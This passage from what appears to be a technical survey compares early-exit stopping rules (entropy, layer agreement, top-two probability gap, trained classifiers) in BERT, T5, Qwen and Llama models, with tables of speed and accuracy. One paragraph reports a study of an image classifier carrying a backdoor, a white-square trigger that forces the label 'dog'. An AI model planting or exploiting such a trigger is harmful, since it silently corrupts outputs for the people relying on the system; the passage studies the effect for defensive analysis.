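Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, used the same rule in BERT, with a classifier after each layer. They trained the classifiers on the correct labels, whereas a tuned lens is trained on the model's own output. On film reviews, stopping early reduced running time by 40 percent and accuracy by 0.6 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, running time fell by only 11 percent for the same loss of accuracy, and a 33 percent reduction lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. They chose the cut-offs separately for each dataset.

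Few inputs stopped at layers, such as layer 11 of BERT, that were no more accurate than earlier ones. Xin and colleagues conclude that an entropy cut-off selects the fastest exit among those of similar quality. A simpler explanation is that an input reaches layer 11 only if its entropy at layer 10 was above the cut-off, so if layer 11 hardly changes the readout, the entropy will usually still be too high to stop.

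### Stopping when successive layers agree

Entropy can keep falling while answers get worse. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on recognizing paraphrases and found that the error rate rose after layer 10 although entropy continued to fall.

They proposed a rule that stops the model once the top answer has stayed the same from one layer to the next a chosen number of times in a row, called the *patience*. If the top answers at five successive layers are A, B, B, B and B, a patience of 3 stops the model at the fifth layer. The rule ignores how confident each layer is and depends only on which answer ranks first, so changing the scale of the logits doesn't affect it.

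With a patience of 6, the agreement rule scored 85.1 with ALBERT on a large test of inference between sentences, compared with 84.6 for the full model, 81.7 for an entropy rule and 81.5 for a top-probability rule. The two confidence rules ran at about 1.9 times the full model's speed, against 1.6 for agreement, so this comparison puts them at a disadvantage. But agreement was still more accurate when Zhou and colleagues compared the rules at equal speed on two tasks. With BERT, the agreement rule scored slightly below the full model.

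Agreement between layers is stronger evidence that an answer is right if the layers make mistakes independently. If five classifiers are each wrong on 20 percent of two-option questions, and their mistakes are independent, all five will agree on a wrong answer only 0.03 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will do so 20 percent of the time. Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers are usually highly correlated, and that combining several layers gave no significant improvement.

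Stopping when successive layers agree would be riskier with a lens on a language model. Gupta and colleagues found that a very common word ranked first at layer 1 on most passages and that later layers usually replaced it. If such a word stayed first for seven layers, a model with a patience of 6 would stop and output it, even if its probability were low.

### Three rules on the same tasks

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compared three rules for stopping early in T5, a model that reads one text and writes another. The first uses the gap between the two highest probabilities in the layer's readout. The second stops when the state's direction barely changes from one layer to the next, as measured by cosine similarity. The third uses a classifier trained to predict from the state whether the layer's top token matches the final one.

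They didn't test entropy, which can disagree with the gap between the top two probabilities. Suppose one readout gives two tokens probabilities of .50 and .45 and five others .01 each, while another gives one token .40 and sixty others .01 each. The first has the higher top probability and the lower entropy (1.4 bits against 4.5), but the second has the larger gap (.39 against .05), so a gap rule with a threshold between those two values would stop only at the second.

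For each rule, they chose a cut-off that would keep the average difference from the full model's text within a set tolerance, with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the average number of layers used per token, out of eight, at a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | News summaries | English to French | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two probabilities | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
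| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Similarity of successive states | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

The gap rule used the fewest layers on all three tasks, but it needs the most arithmetic because it multiplies the state by the whole output matrix at every layer. On the summaries, the total arithmetic more than doubled, although the estimated running time still fell because the next layer can start while the gap is being computed. The similarity rule often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers, so a state that has almost stopped changing is a poor sign that the output has settled.

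Schuster and colleagues also tried an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. It used an average of only 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 layers on the three tasks, with almost no loss of quality. In the summaries, the final token typically ranked first after one or two layers, while the best confidence rule used nearly six layers. No real system could use the oracle, because it needs the final output in advance, but it shows that the final token can rank first long before confidence is high enough to stop. This gap may be larger here than in most language models, because Schuster and colleagues had trained every layer of T5 to predict the next token.

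They also set cut-offs by limiting how much worse the early text could score than the full model's when both are compared with human-written references. In one example, the faster of two early summaries was further from the full model's summary but closer to the reference. Matching the full model shows that the output had settled by the layer where the model stopped, but not that it is right, because an early exit can reproduce the full model's wrong answer.

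### Right answers with low confidence

If later layers sometimes spoil right answers, stopping early could make a network more accurate as well as faster. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how often later layers do this in image classifiers and called it the destructive effect of "overthinking". They added six internal classifiers to VGG-16, a network that sorts pictures into 200 categories, and left the original weights unchanged. The network misclassified 41 out of every 100 pictures, and for 16 of those 41, at least one internal classifier had been right. In some of the other networks and datasets they tested, an internal classifier had been right for as many as half of the errors.

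Chance can't explain these figures, since six random guesses among 200 categories would include the right one only 3 percent of the time. But the figures rely on hindsight. In one example, the final layer classified a picture of a peeled banana as ice cream. If the internal classifiers switch between two plausible labels, one of the labels will often be right, even though nothing at the time shows which.

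A real system has to choose when to stop without access to the right answer. Kaya and colleagues made the network stop once its top probability passed a cut-off. The best cut-off raised accuracy from 58.6 to 60.4 percent, recovering less than 2 of the 16 points. The right answers that later layers changed to wrong ones had an average probability of about .3, compared with about .6 for other right answers, so most of them didn't pass the cut-off.

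The rule worked much better on a sabotaged network. Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such pictures, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 percent of the time and the final layer only 12 percent. Stopping once the top probability reached .8 raised accuracy to 84 percent, because the early classifiers gave the right label with high probability before the last layers changed it.

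### Choosing a rule for large language models

Recent systems still use these statistics, and much of the work in designing them is choosing the cut-off. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fixed entropy cut-off and checks it only every few layers, because each check takes time. It uses the interval between checks that gives the greatest speed on practice questions within an allowed drop in accuracy. After an exit, SimLens still runs the later layers, but only on the start token and the candidate answer, so its accuracy partly reflects what those layers add.

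In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) compared the rules directly in a small Qwen2.5 model. He read the state halfway through the model with a learned matrix and constant, much like a tuned lens. An early token counted as acceptable if it was in the smallest set of tokens covering 90 percent of the full model's probability. When each rule stopped the same share of tokens, the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the entropy gave acceptance rates within about two percentage points of one another. The similarity of successive states did no better than chance, consistent with its poor result in T5.

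The cut-off mattered far more than the choice among the three good rules. In a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan looked for the lowest cut-off on the top probability at which 90 percent of the early tokens were acceptable. The table gives the results for six of the seven types of text.

| Type of text | Cut-off on top probability | Tokens stopped early | Tokens stopped early at .98 |
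|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | .30 | 96% | 50% |
| Extracting facts from news | .62 | 67% | 30% |
| Customer-service replies | .70 | 57% | 22% |
| Explanations in English | .89 | 22% | 9% |
| Python functions | .93 | 29% | 18% |
| Explanations in Chinese | .98 | 8% | 8% |

When developers can't predict what users will ask, they have to set the cut-off at .98 for everything. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar problem in T5 models that write summaries. For a quality loss of about 5 percent, the best cut-off was .7 on one dataset and .5 on another.

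A layer study that applies one probability or entropy cut-off to different kinds of questions has the same weakness. If arithmetic answers pass the cut-off ten layers earlier than Chinese ones, part of that gap may come from differences in calibration between the two kinds of questions.

The standard of 90 percent acceptable tokens applies to the average over all early tokens, so easy tokens can make up for bad ones. An arithmetic token with a probability right at the cut-off of .30 may therefore be acceptable less than 90 percent of the time. In the small model, 99 percent of the most confident tenth of arithmetic tokens were acceptable, but only 32 percent of the least confident tenth were.

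### When a model doesn't stop early

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, argue that stopping early can skip fewer layers in newer models. They measured the share of layers an oracle could skip while losing at most about 5 points of accuracy. The oracle exits once a layer is similar enough to the final one. On MMLU, it skipped 4.7 percent of the layers in Llama2-7B, 0.2 percent in Llama3-8B and none in Qwen2-7B. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception among the newer models, at 7.3 percent.

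Despite these low figures, the earlier layers may already have contained the answers. Wei and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to each layer without a learned correction. When Kaplan did this halfway through the small Qwen model, at most 1.4 percent of the early tokens were acceptable, compared with 61 to 78 percent after adding the learned matrix. A model may fail to exit early because the lens decodes the layer inaccurately, or because the cut-off is too strict for an answer that already ranks first.

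Kaplan also tried a more powerful reader, a small neural network with three times as many parameters. Acceptance rose only from 63.8 to 64.5 percent, and Kaplan concludes that the limit is the information available at that depth. The test is weaker than it seems, because the larger reader got 95 percent of its training examples right and had probably memorized many of them. It might have found more information at that depth if it had been trained on more data.

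### Fluent text with wrong answers

Arithmetic looked like the safest kind of text for stopping early because it had the lowest cut-off and the most early tokens. Kaplan then checked the answers to 60 new problems, using a readout halfway through each of three models.

| Model | Right answers, full model | Right answers, cut-off .70 | Right answers, cut-off .85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
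| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Both cut-offs are much stricter than the .30 that met the 90 percent standard in the smallest model. In one problem, a car travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model correctly answered 15 miles per gallon, but the early-exit version began with a plausible explanation, stated "Miles: 1000" and ended by repeating itself.

A typical reply had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contained the answer. If all five were wrong and the rest were fine, 97.5 percent of the tokens would still match. The acceptance test is also lenient just before a number, where the full model may give several digits a reasonable probability. A high average match can therefore hide errors in the few tokens that answer the question. Averaging KL divergence over every token in a text has the same problem.

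Errors build up as the model writes, so the lost answers don't measure how often a confident layer is wrong about a digit. If each of 200 tokens independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole reply would be free of errors only 13 percent of the time. Stopping early also means the remaining layers never compute their states for that token. Later tokens attend to the states of earlier tokens at every layer, and *River-LLM* (2026) warns that neglecting the missing states severely harms performance. Kaplan approximated them. A cleaner test of a layer's knowledge would be to have the full model write the text and then check the early readout only at the digits of the answer.

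### A confident layer in the wrong language

Chinese explanations needed the highest cut-off in the table, although they covered the same topics as the English ones. Of the tokens that stopped early, 69 percent were acceptable in the Chinese explanations and 79 percent in the English ones. No native speaker had checked the Chinese prompts, so poor translation may explain part of the difference. Kaplan notes that the result fits a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, who reported that multilingual models pass through distinct phases and produce language-specific output late.

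An invented example shows why entropy and probability should be considered together in such a model. Suppose the next word should be the Chinese word for *flower*, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In the middle and final layers, nine other tokens each have a probability of .01.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English *flower* | .00002 | .90 | .01 |
| Chinese word for *flower* | .00002 | .01 | .90 |
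| Entropy (bits) | 15.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Entropy is low by the middle layer, which suggests that the model has settled on its answer, but the probability of the Chinese word barely changes until the end. Together, the two statistics show that the middle layer is confident in an English word with the right meaning. A system that stopped there would print English in a Chinese sentence, even though the model has arguably identified the right concept. Kaplan did not test whether this is why the Chinese tokens failed.

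### When right and wrong answers settle

Prediction depth is the depth after which a model's top answer stops changing. Kim and colleagues say that a model commits to its answer at this depth. They tested whether their five models took longer to settle on wrong answers, which they used as a proxy for uncertain ones. If so, prediction depth would help to identify errors.

The commitment depths, like the probability curves, looked similar for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues correlated commitment depth with being wrong for each of 85 combinations of model and question set, and the correlations ranged from −.17 to .48. Of the values they list, 81 were positive and 58 were below .30, though the shares they give in the text differ somewhat (97 percent and 80 percent). Wrong answers therefore tend to settle later, but the tendency is usually weak.

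A correlation of .30 is too weak to show whether a single answer is right. If half the answers are wrong and the depths are normally distributed, then in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one settles later about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An early-exit system that waits for the answer to stop changing would thus output many wrong answers about as early as right ones. The difference in depth was larger on tasks the model did well on, but this pattern was statistically significant in only two of the five models.

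### Entropy, rank and log loss as predictors of a right answer

Combining statistics from many layers works better than relying on a single cut-off. Liu and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether an answer was right. It used the output token's rank and log loss at every layer, along with the entropy and whether the token was among the top tokens that together cover a given share of the probability.

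With the logit lens, the classifier's AUC was between .75 and .85 across six models on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, and between .71 and .94 on MMLU. Asking the models to rate their own confidence after answering gave AUCs of .51 to .78 on TriviaQA and .50 to .63 on MMLU. The classifier was sometimes only slightly more accurate than always making the more common prediction. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, its accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 74 percent for that baseline.

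The final layer's entropy and log loss were the most important statistics in all six models, and the last five or so layers mattered more than the earlier ones. The top-token indicator mattered least, but Liu and colleagues' measure of importance tends to favor statistics that take many values over yes-or-no indicators like this one. They don't single out rank, which can't help at the final layer if the model always outputs its top token.

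A classifier that used every layer except the last had a higher AUC than one that used only the last, in all six models. It also had dozens of times as many inputs, so this doesn't show that any single middle layer is more informative than the output. Kaya and colleagues found a similar benefit in VGG-16 when they measured how far the internal predictions were from the final one. This disagreement could be used to detect some errors that final confidence missed. Only 5.5 percent of the misclassified pictures showed less disagreement than the average correctly classified one, whereas 24 percent had higher final confidence.

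Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer and found that those on early layers predicted correctness about as well as those on later ones. They take this as a sign that information about correctness is available early. But an early layer's entropy may reflect the type of question. If a model is usually right about film titles and wrong about dates, a classifier that recognizes a question about a film can predict success before the model has found the title. Comparing a model's right and wrong replies to the same question would remove this advantage.
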